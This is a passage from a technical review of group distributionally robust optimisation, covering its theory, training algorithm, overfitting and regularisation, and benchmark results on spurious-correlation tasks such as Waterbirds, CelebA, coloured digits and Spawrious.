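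### Shifts inside a group

Even with exact groups, group DRO only protects against changes in their proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this by changing the smallest group between training and test. In one version of CelebA, the blond men in the training data never wear glasses and those in the test data always do, so no mixture of the four training groups contains a blond man with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy falls from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% on this version.

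The proposed method adds a second worst case by moving the network's internal representation of each training image a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then training on the result. The maximum distance shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so small groups get more protection. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the glasses test to 72.1%, 18 points below its result on the original data. When the test images of one small group of coloured digits were rotated by 90 degrees, group DRO scored 65.9% and the new method 71.8%, but group DRO's results varied by 8.2 points between runs.

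*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* applies a similar idea to US census data, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The groups cross race with income. Every level of education is equally common in training, while the test data keep their natural distribution. Worst-group accuracy is 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method, though the last two results overlap given the variation over ten runs. The difference was larger on test sets ranging from 90% to 10% highly educated people, where group DRO scored about 40% to 45% and the new method, at its best setting, 60% to 63%.

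Both methods still need groups that expose the unstable feature. The added worst case covers small changes to training examples, and changing a digit's colour or a bird's background may be a large change.

### When the worst case and the invariant predictor agree

Researchers studying causal models have asked whether minimising the worst risk over all the changes that could happen gives the invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues say it does for their set of all domains, which allows any change to the equations for the features. Over that set, a predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest worst-case risk, and if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label.

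With smaller changes, the answer can be no. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that in linear models with bounded interventions, predictors other than the causal one can have the lowest worst-case risk. The heater example shows how. Keep $\sigma^2$ at 20 and let the variance of the thermometer's noise be anything up to $V$. The worst case is always $V$, and the best linear predictor for it gives the thermometer a weight of

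$$a_2=\frac{20}{20+V}.$$

This is 0.95 for $V=1$, 0.5 for $V=20$ and 0.1 for $V=180$, and it approaches zero only as $V$ goes to infinity. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves more generally that, in a linear setting, the causal predictor uniquely minimises the worst-case loss if the interventions create unbounded variation in every direction of the features. Otherwise, the strength of the confounding (the influence of hidden common causes) limits how far any predictor with a better worst case can be from the causal predictor.

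Agreement can also arise without extreme changes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies people who change their own features once they know how a model uses them. In the paper's example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Installing a safety feature lowers both the predicted and the actual risk, while choosing another colour lowers only the predicted risk.

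Their proposed predictor uses a set of features called the *stable blanket*, which contains the label's direct causes, its reliable effects, and the other causes of those effects. An effect is reliable if nobody can intervene on it or on any other effect of the label upstream of it. In the heater example, the stable blanket would include the thermometer reading if the thermometer were tamper-proof. The stable blanket is therefore at least as good as the direct causes alone in every domain that the interventions can produce.

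Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable-blanket predictor $f_{SB}$ has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors under the following condition. For every possible domain $e$ there must be a matching domain $e'$, where the stable-blanket features have the same distribution but the unreliable features add no information about the label. The argument is short. For any predictor $f$,

$$\max_{d}R_{d}(f)\;\ge\;R_{e'}(f)\;\ge\;R_{e'}(f_{SB})\;=\;R_e(f_{SB}).$$

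The middle step holds because $f_{SB}$ is the best predictor in $e'$. The equality holds because the blanket features and their relation to the label are the same in both domains. Since this is true for every $e$, no predictor has a lower worst case than $f_{SB}$.

For group DRO to learn the stable feature, the domain that exposes the unstable feature has to be as hard as the others, which is close to the condition for mixtures. Suppose one training domain has a working thermometer and another has a broken one whose reading is pure noise, with $\sigma^2=20$ in both. The stable predictor has a risk of 20 in both domains, and nothing can beat it in the second, so group DRO selects it. But if $\sigma^2$ is only 10 in the domain with the broken thermometer, the stable predictor's risk there is 10, and group DRO puts a little weight on the reading because this lowers the larger risk in the other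 domain. In the coloured-digit task, a domain with a 50% mismatch rate meets the requirement, and grouping by label and colour creates such a domain by reweighting.

Kühne and colleagues also give an example in which no matching domain exists. The label is a fair coin flip, and a sensor reports it. The sensor is always right when a switch is off, and wrong with probability $p<1/2$ when the switch is on. People can set the switch as they like. The stable blanket is empty, because the switch can also depend on the label and the sensor is downstream of the switch. So $f_{SB}$ always predicts one half, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both the sensor and the switch has an error of at most $p(1-p)$ however the switch is set, or 0.09 for $p=0.1$. Ignoring the sensor is a mistake here because it stays informative in every domain, even though its reliability changes.

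In their simulations, a predictor that used every feature did well when interventions were weak, but its error rose sharply as the interventions grew stronger. In the linear simulation, the predictors based on direct causes and on the stable blanket had constant errors, and the stable blanket's error was lower throughout.

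## What happens when a neural network is trained this way?

When each group is one combination of label and unstable feature, the ideal solution of the group DRO objective ignores that feature. A neural network has to approach this solution through many small updates on a limited set of examples. If it fits all of those examples, the loss is close to zero on every group, and minimising the worst-group loss no longer differs from minimising the average loss.

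### One update at a time

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing the loss on the whole training set before every update. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups and adjusting it during training. The weights start out equal, and each step then works as follows:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
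2. Multiply that group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp\bigl(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\bigr)$, so that a high loss raises it a lot and a low loss hardly at all.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set how fast the group weights and the model change, respectively. For networks, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches instead of single examples. Running times stay within 5% of those for ordinary training.

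In the $\theta$ example, the correct label is 0 in the first domain and 1 in the second. Suppose that $\theta=0.1$, both weights are 0.5, $\eta_q=0.5$ and $\eta_\theta=0.1$, and the second domain is drawn for the next update. The loss is $(0.1-1)^2=0.81$, so the second domain's weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.405}\approx0.75$. Dividing both weights by their total of 1.25 gives 0.4 and 0.6. The gradient is $2(0.1-1)=-1.8$, so $\theta$ moves to $0.1+0.1\times0.6\times1.8=0.208$. If the first domain had been drawn, its loss would have been only 0.01, so the weights would have barely changed and $\theta$ would have moved only to 0.09.

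On balance, the second domain gains weight until $\theta$ passes 0.5. The first domain then has the higher loss, and the weights drift back.

Because the updates multiply, each group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_qS_g)$, where $S_g$ is the sum of the losses on all examples drawn from group $g$ so far. With $\eta_q=0.1$, a group whose loss is consistently 0.1 higher than another's has 2.7 times the other's weight after 100 draws from each, and almost 150 times after 500. The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

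### What the convergence proof covers

For convex losses, this procedure provably approaches the group DRO solution. Average the parameter settings over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which this average's worst-group risk exceeds the lowest one achievable. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_T]\;\le\;2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\bigl(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\bigr)}{T}},$$

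where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameter vector, the gradient and the loss. Four times as many steps halve the bound. In the $\theta$ example, with $\theta$ kept between 0 and 1, the limits are 1, 2 and 1, and the bound is about $27/\sqrt T$. Guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.01 would take 7.5 million steps. That is a very cautious figure for such a simple problem, because the bound has to hold for every loss that meets the conditions.

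Two 2026 papers improve on this in special cases. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, study linear regression with squared error. They note that methods that alternate between updating a model and updating group weights need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps. Their algorithm needs only about 4.6 times as many, though each step solves a system of linear equations. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, study groups whose data are stored on separate machines. They prove that each machine's model approaches the group DRO solution at a rate of $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$. Both results require convex losses.

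There is no such guarantee for neural networks, because their training loss is not convex. The updates can settle at a poor solution, and averaging the parameters of several good networks can give a bad one. Sagawa and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the algorithm works well on them.

The bound also assumes fresh examples at every step, but networks are usually trained on the same examples many times. In that case, the proof covers only the worst group's average loss on those examples, which can be far lower than its loss on new ones.

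### When every group's training loss is near zero

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example. Suppose the average training loss is $\delta$ and the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the examples. Because no loss is negative, the average loss on any group is at most $\delta/\alpha$. In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 56/4,795, so the worst group's training loss is at most 86 times the average. As the average training loss approaches zero, the worst group's loss therefore does too, whatever weights the groups have.

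Many networks can reach zero training loss, and they may behave very differently on new examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated classification task. The inputs contain a stable feature, an unstable feature whose correlation with the label is 0.8, and 1,200 columns of random noise. A classifier using only the stable feature would misclassify about one example in a hundred billion. But the unstable feature has a larger scale, so the model learns it faster. The ERM model uses it to classify the majority, then memorises the exceptions by their noise. New exceptions have different noise, so the model misclassifies them.

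Giving the exceptions more weight solves this task only if training stops at the right moment. Deleting majority examples until all groups are the same size is more reliable, because the unstable feature then no longer predicts the label in the remaining data. With reweighting, the network can still reach zero loss by memorising the exceptions, and the unstable feature still helps just as much on the majority examples.

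Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. They started both from pre-trained weights and used standard settings, training until the networks fitted the data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Worst-group test accuracy, ERM | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
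|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with a negation word) | 65.7% | 66.4% |

Each of these networks was at least 99.0% accurate on its worst group in the training data. On CelebA, group DRO brought no benefit. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in this situation, but that is too strong for Waterbirds, where it gained 17 points. Both Waterbirds networks classified all the training images correctly, so the gain probably arose because the two training procedures arrived at different networks among the many that fit the data.

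### How this differs from preferring an unstable feature

Overfitting of this kind would disappear with enough data. If Waterbirds had a million images of waterbirds on land, a network could hardly memorise them by accidental details, so a low training loss on that group would mean a low loss on new images from it. More data would not remove the preference for the thermometer in the heater example, because those calculations already used exact risks, as if each domain had supplied unlimited data.

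The repairs differ accordingly. A common remedy for overfitting is to add a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective, which discourages large parameters. If we add $\lambda(a_1^2+a_2^2)$ in the heater example, the second domain still determines the solution, and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1}=2+\frac{18}{1+\lambda}.$$

The thermometer therefore gets more than twice the weight of the heater setting, however strong the penalty is. With $\lambda=20$, the weights are 0.588 and 0.206.

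Researchers can use held-out data to distinguish the two problems, though a model can have both. If a model does well on a group's training examples but badly on new examples from the same group, it has overfitted. If it does well on new examples from all the training groups but fails in a new domain, the training groups did not represent the shift to that domain.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

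Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty strength $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which stopped the networks from fitting all the training images. They also tried stopping early, training the image networks for one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for three passes instead of 20.

| Dataset and training | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
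|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7% with the penalty, while ERM's fell slightly to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, ERM's fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and when it is trained to minimise the average loss, those are the rare ones. With the strong penalty, the ERM network on Waterbirds correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, against 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation therefore doesn't protect small groups by itself, because it restores the trade-off between groups,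 and the training objective determines which groups the network fits less well.

The best kind of regularisation depends on the network. For BERT, a stronger penalty gave similar or worse results, and only early stopping helped.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more. In the group DRO network for Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points from training to test images on the smallest group and by 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by minimising

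$$\max_g\left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

where $\hat R_g$ is the training loss on group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of examples and $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. In the earlier notation, the baseline is $r_g=-C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Here it allows for a group's expected overfitting, where the earlier baselines allowed for how hard a domain is.

On Waterbirds, $C=2$ worked best. It adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to make the small group's loss about 0.23 lower than the large group's before their adjusted losses are equal. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. A larger constant isn't always better, since with $C=4$ the small Waterbirds groups improved but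 the large ones got worse.

### Is equal weighting enough?

Much of this improvement might come simply from giving small groups more weight. The comparison with equal sampling of groups, already mentioned for MultiNLI, tests this. Sagawa and colleagues also made this comparison on the two image datasets, and tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
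|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling gave most of group DRO's benefit on the two image tasks and none of it on MultiNLI. Some of group DRO's remaining lead on the image tasks may be due to the group-size adjustment, which was tuned only for group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues extended the comparison by trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method, running each five times, and choosing the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, with groups defined by both toxicity and whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy on test data.

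| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling of classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting all groups to the smallest size | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Among the methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Without that dataset, cutting the groups to equal size would have a slightly higher average than group DRO (82.2% against 81.3%), even though it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and about 3% of the CelebA faces. It also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

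Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because negation words help with only a small proportion of the examples. By their counts, 7% of the training examples contain a negation word. Sampling the six groups equally raises that share to 50%, whereas group DRO raises a group's weight only as far as its losses require. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that equal weights are generally not the right ones, but these experiments did not test it directly.

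Ordinary training (ERM) also did much better here than in the earlier study, with 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 63.7%. The wider search over settings probably accounts for much of the difference, and it depended on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for ERM and from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO. ERM with a labelled validation set therefore beat group DRO without one, so if only some of the data can be labelled, it is better to start with the validation set.

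### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained in the ordinary way may already have learned the stable feature but give it too little weight in its final decision. Last-layer retraining builds on this idea. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines it as training the whole network with ERM, then fitting a new final linear layer on held-out data. In its best-known form, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out data contain the same number of examples from each group. Other variants balance only the classes, or weight the examples to approximate balanced groups.

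The held-out data matter because the loss is already near zero on examples the network has fitted, so the new layer could learn little from them. DFR also needs far less computation than group DRO, since the final layer is a small part of the network and fitting it is a convex problem.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared the two methods with very little data. Most of their tasks had 800 training images, with eight in each small group. Both classes had a small group in the symmetric versions, and only one class did in the asymmetric versions. The unstable features were background brightness in a synthetic task (Squares), the opacity of a watermark on smiling or unsmiling faces, gender in the hair-colour task, and the hospital's image colouring in tumour detection (Camelyon17). In a fifth task,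 judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, the unstable feature was the follicle's size, and the smallest group had 93 images.

| Task | Uncorrected network | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
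| Hair colour, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine tasks. However, Delzer and Bender gave DFR no held-out data, so in most tasks it had to reuse 32 training images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already. DFR reached its highest worst-group accuracy on the follicles, where it had 372 images and the network still misclassified 18% of them.

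The conditions were also unfavourable to group DRO. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training. Most of these had fitted every training image, so the losses that drive group DRO's updates were small from the start. On the hair-colour task it gained at most 2.4 points, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reached 86.7% by using it from the beginning of training, with 1,387 images of blond men. Delzer and Bender's validation sets contained only two images from each small group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which made choosing the settings largely a matter of luck. Sagawa and colleagues had warned of this difficulty and had deliberately made their own Waterbirds validation set more balanced than the training set.

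The last column of the table covers counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). This method edits training images until the network's prediction changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, argue that new images can supply the variety a small group lacks, which reweighting cannot do. The argument is sound when a group has eight members. But the comparison favours CFKD, because its teacher in the 2026 study was a classifier trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. Delzer and Bender also helped to develop CFKD, which they rank first.

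With larger datasets, the established methods differ little. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, no longer test shifts in group proportions alone because, they argue, the standard methods now perform similarly on them. They compare methods on data where the smallest group also changes internally, as with the blond men who wear glasses only at test time. Group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on coloured digits (71.3% against 62.9%), but DFR did better on CelebA (65.5% against 59.2%) and CivilComments (40.8% against 34.8%). DFR's result on the digits varied by 8.3 points between runs, so its lower accuracy there may partly be chance.

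Shen and colleagues got better results by changing which data train which part of the network. Their version of group DRO fits the last layer to the training set and adjusts all the other layers to lower the worst-group loss on validation data. It reached 73.9% on the digits, 77.0% on CelebA and 57.9% on CivilComments. This probably helps because validation losses can stay well above zero when training losses have vanished, so they can still be used to identify the worst-off group. The method also trains on examples that the other methods use only for choosing settings. In the digit task, these examples include the rotated images that appear at test time.

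## What do experiments on unseen domains show?

On unseen domains, group DRO usually does about as well as ERM. It does much better in some tests where each group combines one label with one value of the unstable feature.

Some experiments plant an unstable feature in the data, so researchers know what the model should ignore and can reverse its correlation with the label at test time. These experiments can show whether the mechanism that Arjovsky and colleagues described operates in trained networks. Other experiments hold out a real source of data, such as a hospital or a camera site, and can show how often the problem matters in practice. But nobody knows in advance which features will stop predicting the label there, or whether any will.

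### Coloured digits

By the earlier calculation, both ERM and group DRO should classify by colour, which would give 85% accuracy on the two training domains combined and 10% on the test domain. Classifying by shape alone would give 75% in every domain.

Two studies from 2020 trained small fully connected networks on this task. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* reports averages over ten runs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reused the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues for its own methods. Each cell gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy.

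| Method | *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9%, 10.5% | 87.4%, 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 84.3%, 15.2% | 88.9%, 22.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 59.3%, 62.8% | 70.8%, 66.9% |
| Ensemble game, fixed representation | 63.4%, 59.9% | – |
| Ensemble game, learned representation | 64.0%, 49.1% | – |
| V-REx | – | 71.5%, 68.7% |
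| MM-REx | – | 72.4%, 66.1% |
| ERM on uncoloured digits | 71.8%, 71.4% | 73.5%, 73.0% |

IRM and the ensemble games are designed to find an invariant predictor, while V-REx and MM-REx push the domains' risks towards equality. Group DRO's test accuracy is about five percentage points above ERM's in both studies, but far below the 50% that random guessing would give.

The gain probably means that group DRO learned to use shape a little, following it in about one in twelve of the images where colour and shape disagree. Suppose a network follows shape in a share $s$ of these images and colour in the rest. Its accuracy is then $0.10+0.65s$ on the test domain and $0.85-0.10s$ on the training domains. A test accuracy of 15.2% gives $s\approx0.08$, which implies a training accuracy of 84.2%, almost exactly what the ten-run study measured. This fits the calculated weights, because group DRO's weights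 on colour and shape are closer together than ERM's, and an unusually clear digit could make the network follow shape.

In the other study, the networks reached training accuracies of 87.4% and 88.9%. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% on the training domains, so the networks had memorised some of the noisy labels. Memorisation changes a network's answers on new images more or less at random. This randomness raises accuracy on this test domain, because a model that is right 10% of the time would do better by guessing. A small improvement on a reversed domain is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the stable feature.

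*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* repeated the experiment on three similar datasets with the same mismatch rates. In the first, the model classifies coloured pictures as clothing or footwear, and in the second, it classifies coloured shapes as circles or squares. The third uses the clothing and footwear pictures again, but the unstable feature is the position of a small square added to the image. The table gives test accuracy with standard deviations.

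| Dataset | ERM | ERM on the 20% domain alone | Group DRO | IRM | ERM without the unstable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10.5 ± 0.7% | 10.9 ± 0.5% | 15.2 ± 2.5% | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 71.4% |
| Coloured clothing | 22.5 ± 0.7% | 33.3 ± 8.9% | 29.2 ± 8.6% | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 74.7% |
| Coloured shapes | 10.0 ± 0.1% | – | 10.3 ± 0.3% | 51.8 ± 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Clothing with added squares | 20.1 ± 8.1% | 30.9 ± 1.0% | 25.6 ± 9.1% | 63.9 ± 11.0% | 74.7% |

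In theory, group DRO should end up close to ERM trained on the 20% domain alone, because that domain is the least favourable mixture. On both clothing datasets, group DRO scores between ERM trained on this domain and ERM trained on the pooled data, but the runs vary too much to confirm the prediction. The table omits the single-domain result for the coloured shapes because the published figures are identical to those for clothing, apparently by mistake. IRM's 51.8% on the coloured shapes is close to chance.

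### Who chose the settings?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that some of its scores come from tuning on the test set. Someone preparing a model for an unseen domain can't do that. They can tune on held-out data from the training domains, but on coloured digits this selects the model that relies on colour.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, to compare methods under the same search over settings. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) report in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found most of the gains on coloured digits vanish without selection on the test domain. On DomainBed's version of the task, with settings chosen on the training domains, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1%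 for V-REx. These figures are not comparable with those above, because DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn and averages the results, but they do show that IRM and V-REx no longer have a large advantage over ERM.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead used the test domain for model selection on this task. It tried 20 random settings for each method, repeated the search three times, and averaged the best scores from the three searches. ERM reached 29.9% and group DRO 32.5%, compared with 56.3% for V-REx and 60.2% for IRM. Across the three studies, ERM has scored 10.5%, 17.1% and 29.9% on nominally the same task, a spread several times the gap between ERM and group DRO in any one of them.

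### A planted feature in hospital records

The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of settings can matter on more realistic data. They trained recurrent networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from the first 48 hours of 30,680 stays. The training domains were hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States, and the test domain was the South. They tried ten random settings for each method and repeated this search five times.

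They then added an artificial feature that copies the label but is wrong at a different rate in each region, and for 90% of patients in the test region. They chose settings using either held-out patients from the training regions or a separate validation region where the copy is wrong half the time and so carries no information. The table reports AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is chance.

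| Error rates of the copy in the training regions | ERM, settings chosen on training regions | Group DRO, settings chosen on training regions | ERM, settings chosen on validation region | Group DRO, settings chosen on validation region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.697 | 0.724 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
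| No copy added | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.860 |

When the copy is highly reliable in training, both ERM and group DRO do worse than chance in the South. Choosing the settings on the validation region more than doubles both scores, while switching from ERM to group DRO barely changes them. A developer who can get labelled data from one extra domain where the unstable feature behaves differently may gain more by using it to choose settings than by changing the training objective.

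Error rates of 40%, 50% and 60% barely harm either method, as the theory predicts when a mixture of the training domains makes the feature useless. With error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, group DRO scored slightly lower than ERM when settings were chosen on the training regions. This is more surprising, because group DRO should have relied on the copy less than ERM did if it had concentrated on the region where the copy was least reliable. One possible reason is that death rates also differ between regions, from 9% to 14%, which changes how hard each region is to predict. The region with the highest risk may therefore not be the one with the least reliable copy. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

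Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the patients' recorded weight that correlated with the outcome in training and had the opposite correlation at test. With settings chosen on the training regions, group DRO was slightly ahead of ERM in all four versions. Its largest lead, 0.614 against 0.556, came in the version where one training region lacked the correlation, which is the kind of domain group DRO needs, but group DRO's standard deviation there was 0.080.

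In another test, the researchers removed patients so that 60% to 80% of the men and only 5% to 15% of the women in the training regions died. In the test region, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. ERM scored 0.766 without gender as an input and 0.652 with it, while group DRO scored 0.776 and 0.657. Removing gender, the unstable feature, raised the score by at least 0.11, while switching from ERM to group DRO raised it by at most 0.01.

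### Dogs on the wrong background

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a test with images that look more like ordinary photographs. They generated 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds with a text-to-image model, and used an automatic captioning model to remove pictures without a recognisable dog.

In the one-to-one version, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures all share one background. In the hardest split, bulldogs usually appear in the jungle and dachshunds on mountains during training, but all the bulldogs are on mountains at test time.

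The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In its hardest split, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time.

Lynch and colleagues used the two training domains as the groups for group DRO and chose settings using held-out training data, on which every method reached 98% to 99% accuracy. Over six splits, ResNet18, an image classifier, averaged 63.1% test accuracy with ERM and 63.5% with group DRO. The larger ResNet50 averaged 70.2% with ERM and 72.6% with group DRO. On single splits with ResNet50, group DRO ranged from 8 points better than ERM to 4 points worse. The best of the six methods averaged 71.9% on the smaller network and 77.5% on the larger one.

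One would expect a small gain from these groups. In the one-to-one version, reweighting the two domains can only vary the share of pictures with a breed's own background between 87% and 97%, so the background always predicts the breed well.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) ran group DRO on the hardest splits, with one group for each combination of breed and location. Alavi also tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are unstable. All the networks are ResNet50s trained for a fixed time with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with deep feature reweighting (DFR) for comparison.

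| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Group DRO gains 25 points on the one-to-one split but only 6 on the many-to-many split. Most of this difference is probably due to how the groups can be reweighted. In the one-to-one data, every breed also appears on the shared background, so group DRO can put more weight on those pictures, where the background doesn't help tell the breeds apart. In the many-to-many data, the background always reveals which pair the breed belongs to. Reweighting can't change that, because no training picture shows, for example, a bulldog in a desert.

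The choice of groups also seems to affect average accuracy. On the hardest one-to-one split, group DRO's average accuracy was 89.3% in Alavi's experiment, compared with 77.0% when Lynch and colleagues used the domains as groups. The two studies also trained their networks differently, so the grouping may not account for the whole gap.

Even exact group labels help little if the training data contain no examples of the group that matters. Alavi added four artificial marks to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with each mark matching the label 95% of the time. If mismatches are independent, the expected number of training pictures in which all four marks mismatch the label is only 0.05. ERM was 99.2% accurate on new pictures from the training distribution. On the worst group, ERM scored 0.0%, group DRO 34.4%, and Alavi's method, which edits the training pictures to randomise each mark it detects,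 71.3%. Editing can produce combinations that the original data lack, which may also be why a version of this method had the highest score on the many-to-many split, 46.5%.

### Natural domains

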